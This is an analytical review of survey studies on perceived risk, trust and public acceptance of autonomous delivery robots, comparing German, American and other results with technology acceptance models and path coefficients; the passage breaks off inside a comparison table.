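# Perceived Risk, Trust and Public Acceptance of Autonomous Delivery Robots

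## Delivery robots and the surveys used to predict acceptance

A delivery robot is a self-driving ground vehicle that carries goods to a customer. In Europe and the United States, most are pavement robots, wheeled boxes that move among pedestrians and hold a meal or a bag or two of groceries. China's fleets consist mostly of small driverless vans that share the road with cars. The customer orders through an app, a shop worker loads the compartment, and the robot drives to the address with no attendant beside it.

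Kapser and Abdelrahman warned in *Extending UTAUT2 to Explore User Acceptance of Autonomous Delivery Vehicles* that the money spent on developing these vehicles could be wasted if people do not widely accept them. They studied acceptance using a technology acceptance model, which uses surveys of people's beliefs about a technology to predict their intention to use it. Researchers first built such models for office software, and this influenced what the models measure and what they originally left out.

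### Fleets and operators

Starship Technologies (2026), an Estonian company, says it runs the largest fleet of pavement delivery robots. In June it reported more than 3,000 robots in over 300 locations across eight countries, and more than ten million completed deliveries. Starship built its American business on university campuses but is now leaving them and moving over 1,200 robots to supermarket and hot food deliveries in European and American cities. The company says its robots already make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland.

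Rivals have taken over many of the campuses Starship used to serve. Avride, which operated on four campuses the year before, is adding 21 of them, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots make about 1,500 deliveries on a typical day, or about twelve each. Avride also operates on city pavements, and its robots began carrying Uber Eats orders in Arlington, Virginia, in June, according to Egitto's *Arlington’s new delivery robots prompt mix of curiosity, annoyance from locals* (2026).

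Fleet counts can include many robots that are not in daily use. Serve Robotics (2026), which split from Uber in 2021, has deployed more than 2,000 robots across the United States. But only 792 were making deliveries on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, and that figure includes indoor hospital robots from a company that Serve bought this year. Coco Robotics, another American operator, had more than 1,000 robots in September 2024, according to Food On Demand's *Coco’s hybrid fleet of food delivery robots poised for major urban rollout*. The reported fleets of Starship, Serve and Coco total more than 6,000 pavement robots, but considerably fewer are probably on the street at any one time.

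The Chinese fleets are several times larger. The China Communications and Transportation Association counted 47,000 unmanned delivery vehicles in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 10,000 in 2024, according to figures published by BCCCI. More than 100 Chinese cities allow them on public roads. Zelos had 25,000 and Neolix 17,000, so two companies ran nearly nine in ten. Zelos grew partly by buying the delivery van business of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm, according to All About Industries' *Robovans instead of robotaxis*. By 20 August, Neolix's founder put its fleet above 27,000 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Unless its competitors' fleets shrank, the national total had by then passed 57,000. Some of these vans only carry parcels between depots, so the number of robots that deliver to customers is lower.

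### What "unsupervised" means

A delivery robot with no attendant beside it may still rely on a remote worker, and pedestrians cannot see how much the worker is controlling it. The worker may watch several robots on a screen and step in only when one gets stuck. Some robots stop and signal for help, for instance at a crossing where the software cannot determine whether the road is clear. Others are steered by a worker over a video link for much of the trip.

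Coco's robots were operated by humans in 2024, according to Food On Demand, and the company was still adapting them to busy city streets. It did not announce a model that drives itself without relying on remote human drivers until February 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*. The new robot can also use streets and cycle lanes, where it travels at up to 13 miles per hour.

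Starship depends on people much less. R&D World describes the company as pursuing autonomy of over 99 percent, with remote assistance as a fallback. According to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries*, its robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision". The company classes them as Level 4, the engineering body SAE International's term for a vehicle that does all the driving within set conditions and does not count on a person to take over. The two descriptions are consistent if nobody watches each crossing but somebody is on call. It would help to know what the 99 percent measures. If it is a share of operating time, a robot could need up to 36 seconds of human help per hour. If it is a share of trips, up to one delivery in a hundred could need a person, for however long the problem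 lasts.

R&D World reports that Serve also aims for Level 4 within defined zones, but Serve has published no figure for how often its robots need help on real deliveries. According to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*, one supervisor can cover many robots if they rarely call for help, but much of the saving on labour disappears if crowded patios, blocked ramps and roadworks make them call constantly.

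Some delivery robots are supervised in person. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul where commercial delivery robots had been running for more than a year. At the busier site, in the city centre, two to five robots worked at a time while a company employee accompanied them and watched from a distance. Each robot was about 72 centimetres tall and could carry 25.6 litres of goods. An employee also moved each order by hand from an indoor robot to the outdoor one that finished the trip. "Unsupervised" is therefore best taken to mean that no supervisor is right beside the robot. The amount of human supervision varies between companies, and in Coco's case from one year to the next.

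### From office software to delivery robots

Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, published the technology acceptance model in 1989, in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. Companies were buying software that their employees didn't use, and Davis wanted to predict which programs people would take up. He based his predictions on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a system would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort. Davis tested short rating scales for both on email, a text editor and graphics programs, and found that usefulness was the stronger predictor. People will put up with an awkward program if it does something they need, but ease of use can't make up for a lack of usefulness.

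Other researchers proposed rival models over the following decade. Viswanath Venkatesh, Michael Morris, Gordon Davis and Fred Davis compared eight of them in *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (2003) and merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. It has four main predictors:

- Performance expectancy is perceived usefulness under a new name, as when a customer expects a delivery robot to bring dinner sooner than a courier would.
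- Effort expectancy is the expected ease of use: the customer thinks that tracking the robot and unlocking its lid with a phone will be simple.
- Social influence is the sense that people who matter to the respondent think they should use the technology, such as flatmates who already order by robot and recommend it.
- Facilitating conditions are the resources and support a person needs, which for a delivery robot include a smartphone, a step-free entrance and a helpline for when the lid jams.

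UTAUT still described employees, whose employer pays for the software and often requires it. Venkatesh, James Thong and Xin Xu adapted it to consumers in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology* (2012), using a survey of people in Hong Kong about mobile internet. Their version, UTAUT2, is the basis of the main delivery robot studies. It keeps the four predictors and adds three more:

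- Hedonic motivation is the pleasure of using the thing, such as the fun of watching a small robot roll up to the door.
- Price value is the trade-off between benefit and cost, so a customer might think robot delivery well worth a fee of two euros and poor value at six.
- Habit is the tendency to use a technology automatically, as a student might who orders lunch by robot every Tuesday without considering the alternatives.

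Habit is hard to apply to a technology that most respondents have never used. The outcome that all these beliefs predict, behavioural intention, also needs caution. This is the respondent's stated intention to use the technology, which researchers usually measure with statements such as "I intend to use delivery robots when they become available". Most delivery robot studies treat this intention as acceptance, but it is a statement about the future, and respondents make it only as possible customers. The model therefore leaves out pedestrians who have to step aside for somebody else's order.

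### Why researchers added perceived risk and trust

None of UTAUT2's seven predictors covers what might go wrong. This mattered little for a text editor, where the worst likely outcome was a lost document or a wasted afternoon. But a delivery robot moves through public space on its own and could hit someone, lose the shopping or film the street. A respondent could find the service useful, easy, cheap and fun and still not want it, and UTAUT2 would have no variable to record why. Kapser and Abdelrahman reviewed the literature and concluded that trust in technology, perceived risk and a person's general taste for new things might well affect acceptance of delivery robots.

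Both additions had precedents in research on internet services, where customers had to give their card details to companies they could not see. Mauricio Featherman and Paul Pavlou, in *Predicting E-Services Adoption* (2003), added perceived risk to the technology acceptance model in a study of online bill payment. They defined it as the potential for loss in the pursuit of a desired outcome of using a service. The loss might be of money, time, privacy or social standing, or the service might fail to work. They left out physical danger, which online bill payment does not pose, so researchers who apply the definition to delivery robots have to add it.

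Perceived risk in these studies is always the respondent's own rating of how risky or dangerous using the technology would be. It can differ widely from measured accident rates. A person who has just seen a video of a robot collision may rate the risk at six out of seven in a city where no robot has ever hurt anyone, and the model will use that rating.

To study trust, researchers often draw on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), a paper by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman about relations between people at work.

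Mayer and colleagues defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. For delivery robots, this means being willing to rely on the robot, or on those who run it, when it could do harm and one cannot check it. Mayer and colleagues traced trust to judgements about the other party's ability, integrity and goodwill towards the person trusting it. Ability is easy to judge in a machine, but goodwill and integrity make more sense as judgements about the company, so a survey item about "trust in delivery robots" may capture opinions of the hardware, the operator or both.

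Trust and perceived risk are related, but they are not simply opposites. Someone may think that a robot crossing a busy road is dangerous and still rely on the operator to manage the danger, while a person who sees hardly any danger may refuse to rely on a company they dislike.

### How ratings become a path coefficient

The surveys measure each of these beliefs with several statements. Respondents mark how much they agree with each statement, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers combine the answers into one score per belief. The following example uses invented scores for five people.

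| Respondent | Perceived risk | Performance expectancy | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The straight line that best fits the five pairs of perceived risk and intention scores falls by half a point of intention for every extra point of risk. Researchers restate such slopes in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores scatter around their average, to compare predictors with different spreads. All three columns here have the same standard deviation, about 1.58 points, so the restated slope is also −0.50.

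Variance explained describes how closely the line fits the data. The five intention scores average 4, and their squared distances from that average add up to 10. Their squared distances from the fitted line add up to 7.5. Using each person's risk rating to predict intention therefore reduces the total by 2.5, so perceived risk explains 25 percent of the variance in intention. The remaining 75 percent comes from everything else that makes these five people's intention scores differ, including careless answers.

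Adding performance expectancy to the model shrinks the coefficient for risk from −0.50 to −0.33. In this sample, people who see more risk also tend to expect less benefit, so part of the −0.50 reflected low expectations of the service. Performance expectancy has a coefficient of +0.33, and the two predictors together explain 33 percent of the variance in intention. The −0.33 is a path coefficient, which is the estimated change in one variable, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in another when the rest are held fixed. On the original scale, if two people have the same performance expectancy but one rates the risk 1.58 points higher, that person's predicted intention is about half a point lower.

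Real studies use hundreds of respondents and usually estimate many such paths at once, including some between predictors, such as from trust to perceived risk. By the same measure of fit, Venkatesh, Thong and Xu's full model explained 74 percent of the variance in the intention to use mobile internet. A high figure does not establish what causes what, because the researcher chooses the direction of each arrow before the analysis, and the same answers could come from people who first decided they disliked delivery robots and then rated them as dangerous.

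A path coefficient reflects only whether people who see more risk than others also intend to use the robots less. It doesn't depend on how dangerous people think the robots are on average. If all five respondents had rated the risk two points higher, from 3 to 7 instead of from 1 to 5, the coefficient would still be −0.33. A sample that considers delivery robots fairly safe can therefore produce a clearly negative coefficient.

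## How perceived risk lowers the intention to use delivery robots

Two surveys, one German and one American, give the most direct evidence that people who see more risk in delivery robots are less inclined to use them. Both add perceived risk to UTAUT2, a model of technology acceptance, and use nearly the same questions, so their results are fairly easy to compare. On average, the Germans neither agreed nor disagreed that delivery robots are risky, while the Americans mostly disagreed. The path coefficient from perceived risk to intention to use the robots was negative in both countries.

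### A German and an American survey

Kapser and Abdelrahman (2020), in *Acceptance of autonomous delivery vehicles for last-mile delivery in Germany*, surveyed 501 adults between December 2018 and January 2019. Kapser's (2019) doctoral thesis on the same data, *User Acceptance of Autonomous Delivery Vehicles*, describes the recruitment. The survey company Qualtrics emailed members of online panels an invitation that did not mention the topic, so that people with strong feelings about robots would not be more likely to take part. Quotas kept the sample's distribution of gender, age and household income within about one percentage point of the German population's. Kapser excluded six people who had given the same answer to every statement, set a minimum completion time of three minutes and planted an instruction to tick "agree" in the middle of the questionnaire. About half of the respondents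 had never heard of delivery robots, and only 14 had used one.

Participants read an information sheet about the vehicles and then rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Perceived risk averaged 4.22, just above the neutral midpoint of 4, and intention averaged 3.90, just below it. Higher perceived risk was associated with lower intention (path coefficient −0.173), and the model explained 76 percent of the variance in intention. The strongest predictor was price sensitivity, which is how strongly a person reacts to a higher delivery charge. Performance expectancy and enjoyment came next, followed by perceived risk.

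Saravanos, Verni and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating End-user Acceptance of Last-mile Delivery by Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated the study in the United States during the Covid-19 pandemic and added a scale for trust. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and admitted only workers with more than 5,000 approved tasks. Of the 296 participants, 34 failed the attention checks. Sixty percent of the remaining 262 were men. The paper lists only two people aged 30 or under, so the sample includes almost no students, the group on which Starship built its American business.

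| | German survey | American survey |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | December 2018 to January 2019 | During the pandemic (published 2022) |
| People analysed | 501 | 262 |
| Recruitment | Online panels with population quotas | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Average perceived risk (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 2.675 |
| Average intention (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 4.545 |
| Correlation of risk with intention | −0.513 | −0.476 |
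| Path coefficient, risk to intention | −0.173 | −0.121 |
| Variance in intention explained | 76% | 69.6% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the American coefficient runs from about −0.22 to −0.03, so the true figure could be nearly twice as large as the estimate or close to zero. The German coefficient lies well inside this interval. The two surveys therefore give little reason to think that perceived risk matters more to Germans than to Americans, even though Germans perceive more of it.

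### What the risk questions ask

The perceived risk score combines three statements adapted from Featherman and Pavlou's work on online services. Kapser, Abdelrahman and Bernecker (2021), in *Autonomous delivery vehicles to fight the spread of Covid-19*, give the wording and the German averages:

- "Using autonomous delivery vehicles as a delivery option would be risky" (4.37).
- "Autonomous delivery vehicles as a delivery option would be dangerous to use" (4.26).
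- Using them "would expose me to an overall risk" (4.03).

All three statements are about using the service, and the last is explicitly about the respondent. Someone might expect delivery robots to knock over pedestrians and still disagree with the last statement, because they would be indoors during the delivery. The German answers in Kapser's thesis are consistent with this. Separate statements about the safety of the vehicle while it drives itself averaged 4.77, well above the 4.03 for risk "to me". The gap is only weak evidence because the statements are worded differently, but a score based on risk to the user probably understates the danger people see for others.

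The American score uses only two of the three statements. Saravanos and colleagues dropped the first because its overlap with the others exceeded the statistical limit they had chosen. This hardly affects the comparison between the countries. If both teams numbered the statements the same way, the remaining two are "dangerous to use" and "expose me to an overall risk". The Germans averaged 4.15 on these two, which is still almost a point and a half higher than the American average.

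### Why risk can matter where the average rating is low

Saravanos and colleagues concluded that most of their respondents did not consider delivery robots risky, but that perceived risk reduced acceptance. Both can be true because a path coefficient does not depend on the average rating. An American who rated the risk at 4 did not agree that the robots are dangerous, but the model predicts a lower intention to use them for that person than for someone who rated it at 1 and otherwise gave the same answers.

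The average also doesn't show how many people see a high risk. If 72 percent of the Americans had answered 1 and the other 28 percent had answered 7, the highest risk rating, the average would be 2.68, almost exactly the published figure. The average would be about the same if two-thirds had answered 3 and the rest 2, but then nobody would have rated the risk as high.

Neither pattern is realistic, but ratings can't go below 1, so with an average of 2.675 at most 48 percent of the sample can have scored above the midpoint. The claim about "most" respondents is therefore correct. The worried minority could still be anything from nobody to nearly half the sample, and the paper doesn't give the standard deviation, which would narrow that range.

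The German respondents' risk scores were spread almost symmetrically around an average of 4.22, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A bell curve with those values would put roughly three in ten people above 5 and two in ten below 3. The German public therefore probably contains a large group who think the robots are dangerous and a slightly smaller one who think they are safe. An operator who looked only at the average would miss both groups and see a neutral public.

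Few people bring up the danger in their own words, though. Of Kapser's 501 respondents, 89 answered the open question at the end of the questionnaire. Thirty-one called the topic good, cool or interesting, 17 said that the vehicles were dangerous or risky, nine mentioned job losses and eight mentioned theft. Kapser takes the 17 answers about danger as support for including risk in the model. However, the respondents had just rated statements about risk, so they had already been prompted to think about it.

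A single coefficient also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each extra point of perceived risk lowers intention by the same amount. Washington State University's *Delivery robots' green credentials make them more attractive to consumers* describes a study of food delivery in which people who knew and cared more about carbon emissions were more likely to choose a robot. This difference disappeared among people who saw the robots as high-risk, meaning they expected their food to arrive late, cold or spoiled. If high perceived risk can cancel out the robots' environmental appeal, an average slope understates the effect of risk on worried customers and overstates it for everyone else.

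### How large the effect is

A coefficient of −0.173 is hard to judge on its own, so it helps to divide the explained variance among the predictors. A simple method is to multiply each predictor's path coefficient by its correlation with intention, which is their relationship before the model holds the other predictors fixed. In the previous section's five-person example, perceived risk had a coefficient of −0.33 and a correlation of −0.50, which multiply to about 0.17. Performance expectancy contributes the same amount, and together they make up the 33 percent of variance that the model explained.

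For the German survey, 0.173 × 0.513 comes to 0.089, so perceived risk accounts for about 9 percent of all the variance in intention. That is about 12 percent of the 76 percent that the model explained. For the American survey, 0.121 × 0.476 comes to 0.058, or about 8 percent of the explained variance. Saravanos and colleagues published enough figures to do this for their other predictors too:

| Predictor (American survey) | Path coefficient | Correlation with intention | Share of explained variance |
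|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 0.388 | 0.736 | 41% |
| Social influence | 0.179 | 0.599 | 15% |
| Hedonic motivation | 0.162 | 0.644 | 15% |
| Perceived risk | −0.121 | −0.476 | 8% |
| Trust in technology | 0.080 | 0.644 | 7% |
| Facilitating conditions | 0.079 | 0.433 | 5% |
| Price sensitivity | 0.051 | 0.482 | 4% |
| Effort expectancy | 0.034 | 0.442 | 2% |

Gender and the other background variables account for the remaining 2 percent or so. Usefulness accounts for about five times as much of the explained variance as perceived risk does. On these figures, an American operator would do better by persuading people that robots save time than by persuading them that robots are safe.

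These shares are only a rough guide, because the predictors overlap and there is no single correct way to divide up what they jointly explain. The same method applied to Kapser's thesis gives effort expectancy a share of minus 5 percent, which makes no sense as a share. It results from combining a slightly negative coefficient with a strongly positive correlation.

The size of the German effect also depends on which other variables are in the model. When Kapser and colleagues reanalysed the same 501 people's answers in 2021, they added trust in technology and innovativeness (a person's willingness to try new things) and left out effort expectancy and facilitating conditions. The coefficient for risk shrank from −0.173 to −0.089. In Kapser's thesis, which uses the same answers and includes all of these variables, it is −0.070, an effect Kapser calls "small but significant". Perceived risk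 accounts for under 5 percent of the explained variance in that model, compared with 21 percent for performance expectancy. Trust overlaps with perceived risk, so risk explains less when the model controls for trust.

Kapser and colleagues also estimated the coefficient separately for women and men. It was −0.106 for the 254 women, which was statistically significant, and −0.075 for the 247 men, which was not. They concluded that perceived risk is a significant influence only for women. But their test of the difference between the two coefficients gave a p-value of 0.71, so a gap at least this large would be common if the true effect were the same for both. Halving a sample makes each estimate less precise, so a modest effect can easily be significant in one half and not in the other.

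The effect can be converted to points on the original scale using the German survey's standard deviations, which were 1.60 for perceived risk and 1.79 for intention. A fall in the average German risk rating from 4.22 to the American 2.675 would be about 1.55 points, or 0.97 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the effect of 0.173 gives a predicted rise in intention of 0.17 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points, which would take the German average from 3.90 to 4.20. The American average is 4.545, so less than half of the gap between the countries would close even if Germans saw as little risk as Americans do.

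This prediction depends on the coefficient being causal, so that reassuring people would change their intention. It also depends on the slope being the same at every level of perceived risk, and on a rating of 4 meaning the same to a German as to an American. Finally, it depends on people's other beliefs staying the same while perceived risk falls. That seems unlikely, since somebody who stops worrying about theft or collisions might well find the service more useful and more fun.

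If the entire correlation of −0.513 were due to perceived risk's effect on intention, both direct and through other beliefs, the same drop would raise intention by about 0.9 points. With the coefficient from Kapser's thesis, the increase would be only about 0.1 points. The data are not sufficient to determine where in this range the true increase lies, but 0.9 is almost certainly too high because it attributes to perceived risk the effects of everything correlated with it.

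A small change in the average may also matter more than it seems. An increase of 0.3 points could mean that everybody became very slightly keener, or that one person in ten moved from 3 to 6, from mild reluctance to moderate agreement, while nobody else changed their mind. An operator would notice the second change much more, at least if those people then placed orders.

### Whether perceived risk causes the lower intention

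Saravanos and colleagues write that a one-unit increase in perceived risk "leads to a decrease" in intention, and they describe their data collection as a series of web-based experiments. Experiments usually assign people to different treatments at random, but here everyone read the same information sheet. The differences in perceived risk came from the respondents themselves, so other differences between worried and relaxed people could also explain the lower intention.

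Respondents rated both the supposed cause (perceived risk) and the supposed effect (intention to use the robots) in the same questionnaire, within a few minutes, which can produce a distortion called common method bias. For example, someone who finds the idea of a robot at the door vaguely unpleasant may agree that it is dangerous and disagree that they intend to use it, with both answers expressing the same reaction. This would make the link between risk and intention look stronger than it is.

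Some habits of answering have the opposite effect. A person who tends to agree with any statement will rate both risk and intention highly, which hides part of a negative relationship. The published figures don't show which distortion is larger. The first distortion seems the greater worry, because half of the German respondents had just heard of delivery robots for the first time and had to form their opinions on the spot. Their ratings of usefulness and enjoyment correlated at about 0.8, as one would expect if a general liking or disliking of the idea influenced many of the answers.

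As a precaution, both teams removed inattentive respondents and tested whether their scales measure separate beliefs. In Kapser's thesis, the three risk statements have more in common with one another than the risk score has with any other score in the model. This is good evidence that respondents distinguished "dangerous to use" from "I don't intend to use it". It is weaker evidence against a general dislike, which could raise the risk score and lower the intention score without making the two identical.

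The German researchers also chose the direction of each effect in their model in advance, based on earlier studies, and the model closely reproduces the correlations in the data. They therefore can't fairly be accused of searching the results for an explanation that fit. But disliking the robots could still lead people to rate them as risky, rather than the other way round.

The case for cause and effect would be stronger if researchers surveyed the same people again and found that those whose risk ratings had risen then lowered their intention to use the robots. Kapser acknowledges that the German survey is a snapshot and recommends giving people the same questionnaire at several points in time. No study of delivery robots seems to have done this yet with the same group of people.

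Another problem is that the American information sheet described only the advantages of delivery robots. Saravanos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give job losses as an example of what they left out. The low average perceived risk of 2.675 was therefore measured just after people had read about the benefits. If the sheet reassured everyone equally, it lowered the average without changing the coefficient. If it mainly reassured the most anxious, it also reduced the differences between people and could have changed the coefficient in either direction.

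The pandemic may also have affected answers about both risk and intention. Yuen, Cai and colleagues (2022) surveyed 500 people in Singapore for *Consumer acceptance of autonomous delivery robots for last-mile delivery* and found that people who felt more susceptible to Covid-19, or thought it more severe, valued delivery robots more highly. An American who was afraid of infection might have considered a robot safer than a courier and also been keener to use one. Fear of the virus would then produce part of the negative correlation between perceived risk and intention, without any worry about the robots themselves. The German figures don't have this problem because Kapser and colleagues collected their data a year before the pandemic began, although their title mentions Covid-19.

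Both samples also consist of people who fill in questionnaires online. Ninety-nine percent of the Germans shopped on the internet at least occasionally, and the Americans had each completed thousands of online tasks. The samples therefore miss people who avoid such technology, perhaps partly because they distrust it. Their absence probably lowers the average risk rating, and it may also weaken the coefficient because attitudes vary less.

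There is also reason to be cautious about the American null results. Price sensitivity had no significant effect in that survey, and Saravanos and colleagues suggest that companies could charge Americans more. But in *Robots at your doorstep*, Said, Aeschliman and Stathopoulos (2023) studied Americans' preferences among automated delivery options, including pavement robots, and found that acceptance depended strongly on price and delivery time. People who rate general statements about a service they have never used may not know how they would respond to an actual delivery charge. Likewise, a small coefficient for risk in a questionnaire doesn't guarantee a small effect once robots are on the street.

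### Experiments that vary the risk

The most convincing test would randomly assign people to receive different information about the risk and then compare their intentions to use delivery robots. The groups would be alike on average in income, taste for gadgets and fear of infection, so any difference in intention would have to come from the information or from chance.

Researchers have used this design for other machines. In an online experiment, *Autonomy Acceptance Model (AAM)* randomly assigned 236 people to watch a video about a security robot that posed a low or high risk to humans and had low, moderate or high autonomy. For automated driving, *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) randomly assigned people to three groups. One saw a video about the vehicles' weaknesses and possible accidents, another saw a video about how the vehicles prevent accidents,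 and a control group received no risk information. Each participant then experienced one drive with system errors and one without, in random order.

There does not seem to be an experiment of this kind on delivery robots. The nearest is probably *Investigating the impact of anthropomorphic framing*, a video experiment on robots that transport goods, which measured the intention to use them among other outcomes. It varied how human-like the robot seemed and how valuable its cargo was. Valuable cargo raises the cost of a theft, but respondents who see it do not learn that the robot is any more dangerous.

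A video can vary only what people hear about the danger. Exposing them to danger in person raises an ethical problem, which *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) illustrates. In that study, 21 people stood four metres from the starting point of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, and watched it move. The researchers limited its travel to three metres, put its movement on a timer and relied on its ability to avoid obstacles. They also told participants about these safeguards beforehand, to protect them from distress. Telling them was responsible, but it presumably reduced the perceived danger that the researchers were trying to measure.

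An experiment on delivery robots would also have to be large. Suppose an alarming video raised perceived risk by one standard deviation, about 1.6 points, and intention fell by 0.173 standard deviations as a result. Researchers would need about 525 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the video raised perceived risk by only half as much, they would need about 2,100 in each group. The security robot experiment had about 118 people at each level of risk, so it could reliably detect only an effect at least about twice as large as the German coefficient implies.

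## Kinds of risk, and how trust affects them

The perceived risk scores in the German and American surveys come from general statements such as "dangerous to use". They don't show whether a respondent is worried about a collision, a jammed locker, a stolen parcel or a camera filming the front door. Operators need to know which, because each worry requires a different remedy.

People who trust delivery robots see less risk in them. Researchers disagree about whether trust directly increases people's intention to use the robots, lowers perceived risk, or does both. Trust can appear to be the best predictor of intention or an irrelevant one, depending on how researchers build the model.

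### Collisions and failed deliveries

Kapser asked the 501 German respondents about two kinds of risk. Safety risk is the danger to people's health if the self-driving function fails. Performance risk is the chance of a malfunction at the drop-off, such as a locker that won't open or a failed Bluetooth connection. Both were associated with higher overall perceived risk, but the association was much stronger for safety risk (path coefficient 0.658) than for performance risk (0.129). Together with trust, they explained 79 percent of the variance in overall perceived risk.

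Kapser takes this to mean that respondents see a higher risk of accidents than of drop-off failures, but the statements about drop-off failures had a higher average rating (5.0 out of 7) than those about driving (4.8). More likely, people expect both problems but give more weight to driving when they judge the overall risk. That would be sensible, since a collision can injure someone, while a jammed locker only delays a customer. Similar wording probably also explains some of the 0.658, because a person who has just rated the driving as unsafe will tend to agree that the vehicles are "dangerous to use".

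In Kapser's model, worries about driving and about the drop-off can affect intention only by raising overall perceived risk, which has a coefficient of −0.070 on intention. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives effects of −0.046 for driving and −0.009 for the drop-off, which are tiny partly because the model also holds trust fixed. If the two worries are instead the only predictors of intention, the correlations in the thesis give coefficients of −0.33 for driving and −0.15 for the drop-off, so driving predicts intention about twice as strongly.

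Kapser notes that customers take no part in the drive but handle the drop-off themselves. If they still care more about the driving, some may be thinking of the people the robot passes on the way.

### Theft and privacy

Theft worries people more in some places than in others. Few of Kapser's German respondents brought it up. For *Autonomous delivery vehicle acceptance* (2025), Esmaili, Rejali and colleagues asked 1,567 people in Iran, where no delivery robots were operating, what might stop them from using one. About 1,000 answered, and nearly 400 of them named theft of the parcel or the whole robot, while at most 41 mentioned collisions.

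Far more people (173) expected the robots to reduce crashes. Motorcycles make most deliveries in Iran and account for the largest share of the country's road casualties, so a slow robot may seem safe by comparison. Perceived risk therefore depends partly on what the robot would replace, and a German who compares it with a parcel van may reach a different conclusion.

Esmaili and colleagues did not test whether fear of theft directly lowers the intention to use the robots. They tested whether it changes how strongly other beliefs affect people's attitude to them:

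- Ease of use mattered less to people who feared theft. Its coefficient was 0.29 at an average level of worry, but about 0.20 for someone one standard deviation more worried than average.
- Enjoyment mattered more to them, with a coefficient that rose from 0.26 to about 0.36.
- The effect of usefulness did not change significantly.

The researchers suggest that a robot that is easy to use may also seem easy to steal from, and that fun matters more when an activity is risky. The second explanation comes from research on thrill-seeking in online shopping and seems unlikely to apply to a grocery delivery. The two changes are almost equal and opposite, which can happen when a model uses overlapping predictors to explain the same answers. Both changes are small. Attitude has a coefficient of 0.244 for intention, so a change of 0.1 in attitude would shift intention by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

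The main evidence on privacy is a survey of 500 people in Singapore, reported in *Consumer acceptance of the autonomous robot in last-mile delivery* (Koh, Xia and Yuen, 2024). It covered the robots' privacy security, reliability, convenience and compatibility with people's lives. All four affected intention to use the robots, but only through perceived value and perceived risk. People who expect a robot to leak personal data, for example, are less keen to use it because the service seems riskier or less worthwhile. The same applies to reliability, which fits Kapser's finding that drop-off failures add to overall perceived risk.

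None of these three surveys measured collisions, failed deliveries, theft and privacy together, so their results can't be used to rank these risks. The evidence that a specific worry predicts intention is clearest for driving. For theft, the evidence is mostly a count of mentions, and people can easily think of a worry that wouldn't change what they order.

### Three models of trust

Researchers have connected trust, perceived risk and intention in three ways:

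- In a direct model, trust raises intention and perceived risk lowers it, with no path between the two. Saravanos and colleagues used this model in the American survey.
- In a risk-only model, trust lowers perceived risk, and this is the only way it affects intention. Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues (2025), in *The central role of trust and perceived risk*, used it for driverless cars.
- In a combined model, trust raises intention directly and also lowers perceived risk. Kapser and colleagues used this one in their 2021 reanalysis of the German data.

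Suppose a customer reads that a robot company has a good safety record and decides to trust its robots. In the risk-only model, trust makes the customer more willing to order only because a collision now seems less likely. The combined model adds other reasons, such as no longer feeling the need to track the robot on a phone. In the direct model, only those other reasons apply, because trust doesn't change how dangerous the customer thinks the robots are.

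All three models are plausible, and the choice between them makes a large difference to the results.

### Why trust had no significant effect in the American survey

In the American survey, trust correlated with intention (0.644), but its coefficient in the full model was only 0.080 and not statistically significant. An American operator might conclude that trying to earn people's trust is pointless.

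The published correlations show which predictors account for the drop in trust's effect. The following table gives the coefficient for trust as other predictors are added to the model. All the figures except the last are recalculated from the correlations.

| Other predictors in the model | Coefficient for trust |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Perceived risk only | 0.57 |
| Performance expectancy only | 0.31 |
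| All the other beliefs except perceived risk | 0.16 |
| All the other beliefs, including perceived risk | 0.07 |
| The published model, which adds age, gender and other background variables | 0.08 |

Most of the drop in the effect of trust comes from adding usefulness and the other beliefs to the model. People who trust the robots also expect them to be useful and fun, and the model can't show which of these beliefs makes them want to use the service. Adding perceived risk makes little difference when it is the only other predictor, but adding it last reduces the effect of trust from 0.16 to 0.07.

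Whether that last step is appropriate depends on how trust is modeled. Trust has a correlation of −0.628 with perceived risk, and a coefficient of about −0.61 when the other beliefs are held fixed. If trust lowers perceived risk, it has an indirect effect on intention of 0.61 × 0.121, or about 0.07. Adding the direct effect of 0.08 gives a total of about 0.15, which would probably be statistically significant in a sample of this size. The American data are therefore compatible with a modest effect of trust, about half of it through lower perceived risk, which the direct model leaves out.

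The total would be even larger if trust also made people expect the robots to be more useful. The correlation of 0.64 is a generous upper limit, because the total would be that large only if trust caused the entire correlation.

### The German and Hungarian results

Kenesei and colleagues surveyed 938 people in Hungary about cars that drive themselves everywhere. Half of the respondents were 21 or younger, so they don't represent the Hungarian public. Their answers nevertheless follow much the same pattern as the German and American answers about delivery robots:

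| | German survey (2021 reanalysis) | American survey | Hungarian survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Delivery robots | Delivery robots | Driverless cars |
| **Correlations** | | | |
| Trust and intention | 0.776 | 0.644 | 0.831 |
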